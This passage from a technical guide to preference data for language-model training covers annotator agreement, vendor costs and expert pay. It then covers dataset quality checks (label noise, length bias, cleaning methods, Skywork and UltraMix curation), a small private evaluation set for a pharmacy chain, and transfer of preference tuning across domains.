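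Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to compare. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper behind the TL;DR dataset, reports agreement ranging from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the closest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest ones. A developer could raise its agreement rate by choosing pairs with an obvious winner, but a model learns little from those pairs.

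Repeated labels improve accuracy more than they improve agreement with researchers, because researchers make mistakes too. In the summarisation project, taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the cost. Suppose everyone, researchers included, independently picks the better response 83% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.83² + 0.17² of cases, or 72%. A majority of three is right 92% of the time but agrees with a researcher in only 78% of cases, close to what the project observed. On these assumptions, the extra labels cut the error rate from 17% to 8%. They would help much less if the annotators made the same mistakes because of a shared misunderstanding.

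A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If two annotators agree on 73% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and with 1,000 pairs it is still nearly three. The disputed pairs are more useful than the percentage. If half the pharmacists prefer a response that asks which blood pressure tablets a customer takes and the other half prefer one that answers straight away, the chain can settle the disagreement by adding a sentence to the instructions. Rewriting the instructions won't help if the pharmacists all understand them but still disagree about which response is kinder.

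### Buying from a vendor

A developer can hire a vendor such as Scale AI to recruit and manage annotators. According to Lambert, vendors can't meet demand and favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Buyers have to reserve annotators for maths and coding weeks ahead. A team can't always postpone collection, because the vendor plans its workforce weeks or months in advance.

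Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks agreeing on what a good label looks like, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches. The data should be visibly improving the model by week four or five. For that to happen, the buyer has to train on each batch, evaluate the result and tell the vendor what to change, all before the next deliveries arrive.

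If a team has no working training pipeline, its data goes stale while it builds one. The contract keeps running, so annotators spend the last weeks comparing responses from a model that the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. A buyer that hopes to publish its data should negotiate that right before signing.

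This is one practitioner's account, and Lambert expects the process to become more automated. Still, the account suggests that a first-time buyer should pay for a small batch and complete a training run on it before committing to six weeks.

### The price of a comparison

The estimate of $1.30 for a human-labelled pair comes from Anthropic's red-teaming project. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000. Banerjee and colleagues divided that by the roughly 39,000 items in the paper and, separately, by the roughly 45,000 in the public release. This gave about $1.55 and $1.30 per item, and they used the lower figure. The pay rates are consistent with this, since most workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation.

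However, each of those items is a whole conversation. The worker chose the more harmful of two responses after every turn, and most conversations had one to four turns. A four-turn conversation therefore produced four comparisons at under 40 cents each, and that price also covered writing the prompts. A price of $1.30 is probably too high for quick choices between short responses, and probably too low for long responses that need careful checking, since it buys about five minutes of work at $15 an hour.

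Pay also depends on where the annotators live. *Safe RLHF* (2023) estimates that its crowdworkers earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least double the local average, whereas Ganguli and colleagues aimed to pay at least California's minimum wage of $15.

The larger omission is the cost of engineers' time and of training and running the models. Ganguli and colleagues say these raised the total to at least ten times the cost of the crowdworkers. That makes at least $600,000, or around $15 a conversation. The work also took about eight months, from November 2021 to June 2022. Their ratio won't apply exactly to other projects, because they were studying models of several sizes, and an interface costs about as much to build for 1,000 comparisons as for 10,000.

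### What experts earn

Pay for experts varies so widely that an average would mislead. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards for this kind of work, the median advertised rate on 4 December 2026 ranged from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another for medicine and nursing roles, and from $20 to $141 for law. Location explains only part of the gap, because even among roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform for law, medicine and finance advertised 12.5 times as much as the lowest.

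Some offers are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists. An even larger figure, $1,000 an hour, appears in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

Mercor, one of the largest companies in this market, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, less than one hour's pay at the best median rate for medicine. Few people can therefore be earning that rate for a full day's work.

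### A budget for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants 10,000 comparisons, and an expert needs ten minutes to read each pair of responses, check the facts and write a sentence of explanation. The ten minutes is an assumption, and halving it would halve the expert figures below. Having an expert label each comparison once would take 1,667 hours.

| Annotators | Rate | Each pair labelled once | Each pair labelled twice |
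|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $1.30 to $1.55 a label | $13,000 to $15,500 | $26,000 to $31,000 |
| Lawyers | $20 to $141 an hour | $33,000 to $235,000 | $67,000 to $470,000 |
| Doctors and nurses | $37 to $180 an hour | $62,000 to $300,000 | $123,000 to $600,000 |
| Attorneys at the top advertised rate | $400 an hour | $667,000 | $1.3 million |

These sums cover only the annotators' pay. A vendor adds its own costs and profit, and the developer must also pay its engineers and whoever writes the instructions.

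Time may be a tighter limit than money for a company that uses its own staff. Ten pharmacists each working one eight-hour day a week would need about 21 weeks to label every pair once and 42 weeks to label every pair twice. By then the chain would probably have replaced the model whose responses they were judging.

A second label shows where annotators disagree but not who is right. At 72% agreement, they would disagree on 2,800 of the 10,000 pairs. The chain could drop those pairs, which would leave 7,200 but remove many of the difficult cases it most needs. Or it could get a third label for each, which would take about $3,600 with crowdworkers or another 467 hours with experts. OpenAI had most of its InstructGPT comparisons labelled only once to save money, which Ouyang and colleagues list as a limitation. A compromise is to label every pair once and a random tenth twice. This would add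 167 hours for the chain's experts and give a fair estimate of how often they disagree.

### The cost of a free dataset

Downloading a public dataset takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Buying three judgments for every pair in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $158,000 at $1.30 per judgment, not counting any extra pay for the specialists who judged its code and science questions.

The expense comes afterwards, from checking whether the data suits the application. A lawyer has to read the licence and any terms for the models that generated the responses. Someone who knows the application has to read a sample of the data. If the pharmacy chain's experts spent ten minutes on each of 300 pairs, the review would take 50 hours and cost between $1,850 and $9,000 at the rates above. Engineers then have to convert the data and run a trial.

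The trial may fail for reasons that are hard to see in a sample. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human-labelled dataset produced much worse models than another, and that limiting it to certain subjects and removing duplicates didn't close the gap. Even if the team rejects the dataset, several weeks of checking usually costs far less than collecting new data.

### Feedback from an application's own users

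An application with enough users can collect tailored preference data without hiring annotators. OpenAI has shown some ChatGPT users two responses side by side and let them choose, and Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. The prompts and choices come from the product's actual users, and the responses come from its current model. But the developer can't instruct users on how to choose, and like voters on public websites, they choose for their own reasons.

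Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons take less effort to use, but each rating covers one response instead of comparing two, so DPO can't use it directly. Lambert points to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that works from single responses marked good or bad.

The speed of this method depends on traffic. If the pharmacy's help line answers 2,000 questions a day, shows a second response for 5% of them, and gets a choice from half of those customers, it collects 50 comparisons a day and needs 200 days to reach 10,000. Generating 100 extra responses a day costs very little money, but reading them may burden customers. Someone worried about a drug interaction wants one answer, and may take two as a sign of uncertainty.

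The chain would also have to tell customers what it records and remove identifying details before anyone outside saw the data, which is harder when the questions are about people's health. It could show customers only pairs in which both responses were safe, because a customer might follow a dangerous answer that an annotator would just mark as worse. User feedback can therefore help the chain choose between two acceptable answers, but the chain would still need to pay pharmacists to judge the unacceptable ones.

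## How can a developer tell whether a public dataset is good enough, and improve it?

A public dataset can have a suitable licence and sensible-looking examples and still not improve an application. In 2024, Shen and colleagues noted that developers generally believed carefully curated datasets were better, but that nobody had a rigorous way to compare datasets. They proposed measuring how much a reward model improves with more of the data, how much wrong labels harm its performance, and how much the two responses in each pair differ.

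They applied these measures to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a release of Chatbot Arena votes, and a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs. They trained several reward models on each dataset, starting from language models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then tested them on pairs held back from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety pairs.

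### Size and contrast

The largest reward models' accuracy on the held-out pairs improved least with extra data. Some datasets were also much more repetitive than others. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF came within 5% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of the pairs, while those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half.

More training data often made no difference to RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave a higher score than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues don't name the category, but it was probably safety, where PKU-SafeRLHF scored highest at every size. UltraFeedback scored highest on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning. The result is a reason to match the data to the task, not to prefer small datasets in general.

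A developer can repeat this check by training on a tenth of a dataset, then a quarter, then all of it. If accuracy on the application's own questions stops rising after a quarter, the remaining pairs add little, and data from a different source would probably help more.

Shen and colleagues measured contrast by calculating how similar the embeddings of the two responses in each pair were. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They trained reward models either on dissimilar pairs or on a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more. Filtering this way could even do harm by discarding important pairs. For example, two answers that differ only in the dose of ibuprofen would have almost identical embeddings, but a pharmacy chain would want its model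 to learn from that pair.

### Random mistakes

Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of the training pairs. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a share of each reward model's best accuracy:

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
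| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant". That description is too strong for the lowest figure, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model was right 70% of the time before the swaps, keeping 95% of that accuracy would leave it at 66.5%, a small loss. Keeping 79% would leave it at about 55%, so it would lose about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

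Still, most of the reward models coped well, and a short calculation explains why. Let $p$ be the chance that an annotator prefers response A, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labels that get flipped at random. The chance that the final label favours A is

$$p' = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $p$ at 0.8 and 30% of labels flipped, $p'$ is 0.56 + 0.06, or 0.62. Response A still wins most of the time, so a reward model with enough data still ranks it first, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin between the two scores falls from $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39, to $\log(0.62/0.38)$, about 0.49. Accuracy barely changes because it depends only on the order.

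The experiments showed the same shrinkage, with predicted probabilities clustering around 0.5 as the noise increased. This improved calibration, which is how closely a reward model's confidence matches how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. A lower calibration error doesn't show that the data is better, because a reward model that predicted 0.5 for every pair would have an error of zero.

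When 30% of preference labels are randomly flipped, a developer needs roughly six times as many labels to establish with the same confidence which of two responses is better. The flips also shrink the reward gap between the responses, which weakens RLHF because a policy trained with the same penalty $\beta$ moves less toward the better response.

### Systematic mistakes

None of this applies when the mistakes favour a particular kind of response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the comparisons in a dataset are between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one. Careful experts would choose the right answer 80% of the time, but hurried labellers make the opposite choice 70% of the time. The right answer then wins only 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%, of these comparisons.

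A reward model trained on these labels will rank confident wrong answers higher, and adding more labels from the same people will reinforce this error. This happens even though only 3.5% of all the labels are flipped, far fewer than the 30% that did little damage when flipped at random. Testing on pairs held back from the dataset won't expose the problem, because the same labellers made the same mistakes there.

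Length is the best-documented case. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and found that always picking the longer response matched the voters about 60% of the time. One reward model they tested, Starling-RM-34B, agreed with 63% of all votes but only 39% of those that the shorter response won. Voters may have had good reasons to like longer answers on average, but a reward model that does worse than guessing when voters prefer the shorter answer has mostly learned to reward length.

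Filtering can't easily fix such a bias, since the mistaken labels look consistent with one another. Developers can instead add pairs in which the shortcut fails. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and in-house data. For some of the in-house pairs, one model rewrote a prompt to make it slightly off-topic, and a strong model answered the rewritten prompt. Its polished but irrelevant answer became the rejected response, and a weaker model's answer to the real question became the chosen one. A pharmacist could write similar pairs by hand, matching a plain correct answer with a longer, more confident one that gives the wrong dose.

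### Five datasets under the same training

Published scores for different datasets are hard to compare because the teams behind them used different models and settings. In the November 2025 study cited earlier for its prompt breakdown, Djuhera and colleagues avoided this problem by training eight models with DPO on each of five public datasets, using the same settings, and testing the results on 14 benchmarks. The datasets were the three named earlier, a general-purpose mix called ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks.

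The table shows results for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and ARC is a set of school science questions. The last row shows results for a mixture that Djuhera and colleagues built themselves.

| Preference data | Llama, all benchmarks | Qwen, all benchmarks | Llama, HumanEval | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
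| Tulu 3 mix | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 70.7 | 45.1 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 |

The code dataset raised Llama's programming score by almost 13 points but lowered its science score by ten. Llama also lost about seven points on HellaSwag and six on WinoGrande, two tests of common sense. With the same data, Qwen gained 12 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and lost nothing on ARC, a science test. Its largest drop on any benchmark was less than three points. A developer can't predict from other people's results how much a specialised dataset will harm its own model, so it has to test for losses as well as gains. Researchers still use the code dataset in broader training mixes. *Reward Modeling from Natural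 Language Human Feedback*, from January 2026, includes 8,000 of the dataset's pairs.

These comparisons show which dataset works best when used whole, but not which has the best pairs, because the datasets differ greatly in size. Djuhera and colleagues attribute part of HelpSteer's weak result to its small size. *NOBODY Was There* (2026), a study of models that work with images, handles the size difference by drawing 5,844 pairs at random from each public dataset, or every usable pair if there are fewer, and training the same model on each sample. A developer can use that design to decide which source to expand.

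### Using one reward model to check another's data

Djuhera and colleagues also looked for bad labels. They scored every response with FsfairX, a public reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and checked whether the chosen response got the higher score. In four of the five datasets, it did in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the code dataset, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to spot.

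The reward model makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20% to 30% of the labels doesn't mean that this share of them is wrong. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time, the reward model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 72% of pairs and both wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%. If the labels are right 80% of the time and the reward model 90%, they also agree on 74%. A developer therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone how many of the disputed labels are correct, which is 69% in the first case and 31% in the second.

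The errors may also be related. Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX independent and credit it to a 2024 paper by Dong and colleagues. Dong's team also assembled 700,000 pairs for training reward models, and *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that this collection includes UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. If FsfairX learned from some of the labels it was later used to check, it would tend to repeat their mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, which rules out a quirk of FsfairX but not a bias that both models share.

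Liu and colleagues found such a bias while selecting data. A reward model called ArmoRM often gave higher scores to responses from Llama 3 8B than to responses from the 70-billion-parameter versions, which they thought implausible. They subtracted 0.1 from all the 8B model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models. The correction worked for them, but they chose its size by judgment.

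### UltraMix

Even an imperfect reward model can help choose which pairs to keep. To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues combined a reward model's scores with Llama 3.3 70B's ratings of the prompts. They kept a pair only if its prompt was rated good or excellent and not very easy, and if the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. They then dropped the pairs whose chosen responses scored in the bottom quarter of each dataset, or the bottom 80% for the code dataset so that code wouldn't dominate. After they removed duplicates, about 170,000 pairs remained.

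Llama trained on this first version barely beat Llama trained on the Tulu 3 mix, and was worse at programming and following instructions. The filters had removed too many ordinary requests for information. The team therefore added 17,000 maths and code pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. The final dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tulu 3 mix, the best single dataset, yet it gave all eight models a higher average score. The gain was 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen.

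Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the recipe after seeing the benchmark results, then reported the improvement on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from fitting the mix to those tests. It is reassuring that the gain was consistent across eight models, six of which were not used in the adjustments described. A developer can use the same method with questions from its own application instead of the benchmarks, provided it sets some of those questions aside for a final check.

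### Skywork: smaller, then much larger

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI had made a similar argument for selection a year earlier. They collected 378,000 public pairs and cut them to about 80,000. Most came from Magpie, a family of fully synthetic datasets, from which they kept the highest-scoring 30% of the maths and code pairs and the top 10% of the rest. They also included OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected responses look polished but contain specific errors, so it also supplies pairs on which a shortcut, such as preferring polish, fails.

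| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench | Gemma 2 27B on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's 378,000 pairs before filtering | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's 80,000 selected pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from starting with different datasets, although Liu and colleagues summarise the result as quality over quantity. Cutting the collection by almost four-fifths raised one reward model's accuracy by only 0.7 points and the other's by 1.2. The shorter training time may matter more than that gain.

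The reward models were also less useful than their scores suggested. Frick and colleagues tested the larger one, which led RewardBench at the time, on their Chatbot Arena votes. It agreed with 57% of them, less than if it had always chosen the longer response. They then used nine reward models to pick training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and put the resulting language models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. The language model trained using the Skywork reward model was rated 1173, no better than the original Llama at 1178. The most successful reward model raised the rating to 1216.

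*Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 2025 sequel, acknowledges the problem. It reports that as scores on RewardBench rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks don't reliably follow. The team began with 40 million public pairs, and this time had people check some of them. Each of eight rounds worked as follows:

1. People verified the labels on a set of pairs, following detailed rules.
2. The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
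3. For each checked pair, the team pulled similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It took eight if the reward model had got the checked pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently the reward model had got it right.
4. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in front of them as examples.

These rounds covered about a million pairs. An automatic stage then used the best reward model and another trained only on human-checked labels to decide which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep or relabel. The final set has 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. The new model scored 77% on Frick and colleagues' Chatbot Arena votes.

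Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a test on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the reward model the team started with. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous record.

The human checking made the biggest difference. In an experiment on the first round, human filtering raised the average score by 2.3, while filtering by language models without human examples raised it by only 0.1. The paper suggests that the language models it used may have been too weak, so today's much stronger ones could narrow the gap.

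How people checked the labels mattered too. Starting from a score of 71.0, the team compared three ways of working:

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Hiring people to reread a public dataset is a poor investment unless they can check facts. Unlike NVIDIA with HelpSteer3, Skywork let its annotators consult language models, as long as a person made the final decision.

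### Remove the suspect pairs or flip them?

Most developers can't organise eight rounds of human checking, so they use automatic cleaning. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 such methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, then scored the trained models' responses with a reward model that had not been used for cleaning.

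The method that scored best on all four datasets used six public reward models to check each pair. If more than half of them scored the rejected response higher, the researchers removed the pair or flipped its label. The table compares this method with using GPT-4o as the only judge. The numbers are average reward scores, which have no natural unit and are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Six reward models, remove | Six reward models, flip | GPT-4o, remove |
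|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Flipping the labels of suspect pairs was worse than removing the pairs in every case, and it was very harmful on PKU-SafeRLHF. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had vague prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so labeling either one as better isn't useful. Other suspect pairs were already labeled correctly, so flipping made their labels wrong.

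*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the opposite. Flipping pairs that its process had discarded and adding them back raised the best reward model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. This is most likely because Skywork's process used human-checked labels and was better at identifying pairs that were actually reversed. The two teams also tested different kinds of model, reward models for Skywork and language models trained with DPO for Yeh and Li. A developer without human-checked labels should remove suspect pairs rather than flip them.

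Whether cleaning helps depends on the dataset. Yeh and Li repeated the six-model removal with five language models. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward rose for all five. On HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA had already filtered carefully, it fell for three. Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o rated the new responses at least as good as the old ones. This measure counts ties in favour of cleaning, so a result somewhat above 50% can still mean the cleaned data was worse.

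No one knows for certain which labels in these datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li can't say how many good pairs each method discarded. Their six reward models may also not be independent. They came from the top of the RewardBench ranking, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 models there shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Cleaning with public reward models can also remove correct labels from a specialised dataset. These models are trained on general preferences, so their scores will conflict with labels that follow an unusual rule. If a pharmacy chain's annotators chose the response that asked which blood pressure tablets a customer takes, six general reward models might well give a higher score to the one that answered straight away. Cleaning would then delete the pairs that show how the chain's assistant should differ from a general chatbot. It is safer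 to use these methods only on the public data and have the chain's pharmacists check its own labels.

### A test with 400 pairs

All these methods improve a dataset by someone else's standard, so a developer still needs some labelled pairs of its own to find out whether the dataset suits its application. It needs far fewer pairs for this than for training.

The pharmacy chain could take 400 questions from its help line, have the model it plans to train write two answers to each, and ask its pharmacists to choose between them under the chain's rules. It would then train a reward model on each candidate dataset, always starting from the same base model, and count how often each reward model scores the pharmacists' choice higher. It could test existing public reward models the same way, without training them.

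If a reward model is right on 65% of 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{400}} \approx 0.047$$

or about five percentage points. The true figure is probably between 60% and 70%, which is clearly better than guessing. With 100 pairs the margin would be more than nine points, and a score of 65% would mean much less.

The chain should label more than 400 pairs if it lets pharmacists declare a tie. In MultiPref, a public dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), 26% of the annotations on pairs of usable length were ties, which the researchers left out of training and testing. At that rate, the chain would need to label about 540 pairs to get 400 without ties. At ten minutes a pair, that would take 90 hours and cost about $3,300 to $16,200 at the advertised medical rates given earlier.

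A developer needs two comparisons to interpret a score of 65%. The first is with the score from always picking the longer answer, which is easy to calculate. If that rule gets 62%, the reward model may have learned little beyond preferring longer answers. The second is with the best score anyone could expect. If each pharmacist picks the truly better answer 83% of the time, even a perfect reward model would match only 83% of their labels. Having a second pharmacist label 100 of the pairs would give a rough estimate of this ceiling.

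Developers should test two candidates on the same pairs, because the pairs on which they agree don't affect the difference in their scores. Suppose two reward models disagree on 100 of 400 pairs, and the first is right on 60 of those and the second on 40. The first is five percentage points more accurate overall, with a margin of error of just under five points, so its lead is probably real. Testing them on separate sets of 400 pairs would give a margin of more than six points, too wide to tell whether a five-point lead is real.

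Frick and colleagues' experiment supports this kind of test. Of the measures they tried, a reward model's accuracy on individual human votes best predicted how well people liked the language model trained with it, with a correlation of up to about 0.8. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation. These figures are rough because the experiment covered only nine reward models, and a measured correlation of 0.8 could reflect a true one as low as 0.2. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest types of prompt also predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, probably because the language model can exploit any weakness during training. The chain should therefore measure accuracy separately on subjects such as drug interactions, even though 100 pairs on that subject would give only a rough figure.

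A private test also avoids contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. About 5,000 prompts in Skywork's 80,000 pairs overlapped with RewardBench, as did more than 15,000 in the 700,000-pair collection. Removing most of the overlap slightly raised Skywork's scores, so the overlap hadn't inflated them, but a developer can't assume the same of other datasets. Questions from the chain's help line are unlikely to appear in any public dataset.

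The chain can still make the test unreliable by using it too often. If it tries ten reward models that are all really 65% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the top score will be about 69% by luck alone. Labelling another 200 pairs and scoring only the winner on them would show how much of its lead was luck.

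## Do preferences learned from one task carry over to another?

The 400-pair test shows whether a public dataset suits an application, but not why a dataset fails. One possibility is that the application has different prompts but the same standard for a good answer. A reward model trained on one-paragraph questions about renting might have to compare answers about a forty-page lease, but an answer that cites the right clause is still better than one that cites the wrong clause. The other possibility is that the standard is different. A chatty summary of a news story suits a message to a friend, but a newspaper needs a formal one, so the same pair of summaries would get opposite labels.

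More data from the old task can fix the problem of unfamiliar prompts if it includes some like the new ones. It helps much less when the new task judges responses by a different standard. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs under the old standard, and the new standard reverses 20% of the labels. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the reversals, its accuracy under the new standard is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Learning the old standard perfectly would raise that only to 80%. If the new standard reversed half the labels, even a perfect model of the old standard would do no better than chance.

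### Training on one domain and testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested whether preference tuning carries over to a new domain in three tasks. In summarisation, they trained on preferences about Reddit posts and tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In question answering, they trained on SHP's engineering forum and tested on its cooking forum. In safety, they trained on the cybercrime examples in PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on those about violence and physical harm.

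The experiments compared five training methods on two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The methods were DPO, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), proximal policy optimization (PPO), odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). ORPO combines imitation and preference training in one stage. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For the first two tasks, the score is the win rate against human-written outputs, as judged by GPT-5-nano. For safety, it is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

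Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on engineering questions raised the share of engineering comparisons that Llama won from 54.6% to 60.7%, but left its share on cooking almost unchanged, at 61.4% before training and 61.5% after. The trained model did about equally well in both domains, but this doesn't prove that the preferences carried over, because the base model already did as well on cooking.

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that their judge was also overlooking a difference in style. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the engineering-trained model wrote mostly about controlling fat and smoke. The researchers wrote a second judging prompt that penalised technical language, and this model's win rate on cooking fell by 3.8 points. However, the win rate of a model fine-tuned on answers from the cooking forum itself also fell, by 3.5 points, so the new prompt probably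 penalised more than an engineer's style.

When training on cybercrime prompts made a model safer, the benefit carried over to violence. KTO raised OLMo's safety score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. The paper nonetheless concludes that refusing cybercrime requests doesn't transfer to violence, since both models still gave flagged responses to more than half of the violence prompts after fine-tuning on the preferred cybercrime responses. But those models did little better on cybercrime, so they had hardly learned to refuse, probably because many of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe.

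### From Reddit posts to news

Transfer was hardest for summarisation, because both the texts and the expected style changed. The table shows Llama's win rates after training only on Reddit data. Each preference method was applied after supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
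| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO and similar methods specialise too much in the source domain, while GRPO avoids this. Llama's results on news don't support that conclusion. Compared with fine-tuning alone, DPO, PPO and GRPO all raised its win rate on news by 22 to 24 points. The gaps between Reddit and news differ because DPO added 30 points on Reddit, while GRPO added three and PPO lost 15. A small gap of this kind doesn't help a developer who cares only about news. Llama also had a gap of 29 points before any training.

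OLMo is a better test because its gap started at only 2.6 points. The researchers fine-tuned it on examples from both domains and then applied DPO with Reddit preferences. Its win rate rose by 46 points on informal Reddit posts and 28 on formal news, so about 60% of the gain carried over.

Fine-tuning before DPO made a large difference. Llama trained with DPO on Reddit preferences won only 38.3% of the news comparisons without it, but 68.5% when first fine-tuned on examples from both domains. The news examples were ordinary summaries that nobody had compared or labelled. A pharmacy chain that wants to reuse public preferences could likewise start by fine-tuning on its pharmacists' past replies.

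### Pseudo-labelling

A developer with prompts for a new domain but no preferences can use a larger model to generate the preferences, which is known as pseudo-labelling. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write three responses to each prompt in the target domain. They labelled each response as preferred and the original human-written text as rejected, without comparing the two. They later had GPT-5-nano check 200 pairs, and it rated the Llama response better in about 97% of them.

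Other researchers use the term more narrowly. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a small model learns from 30% of a dataset's human labels and then chooses between the existing responses in the rest of the dataset. This reduces the human labelling needed, but the domain stays the same.

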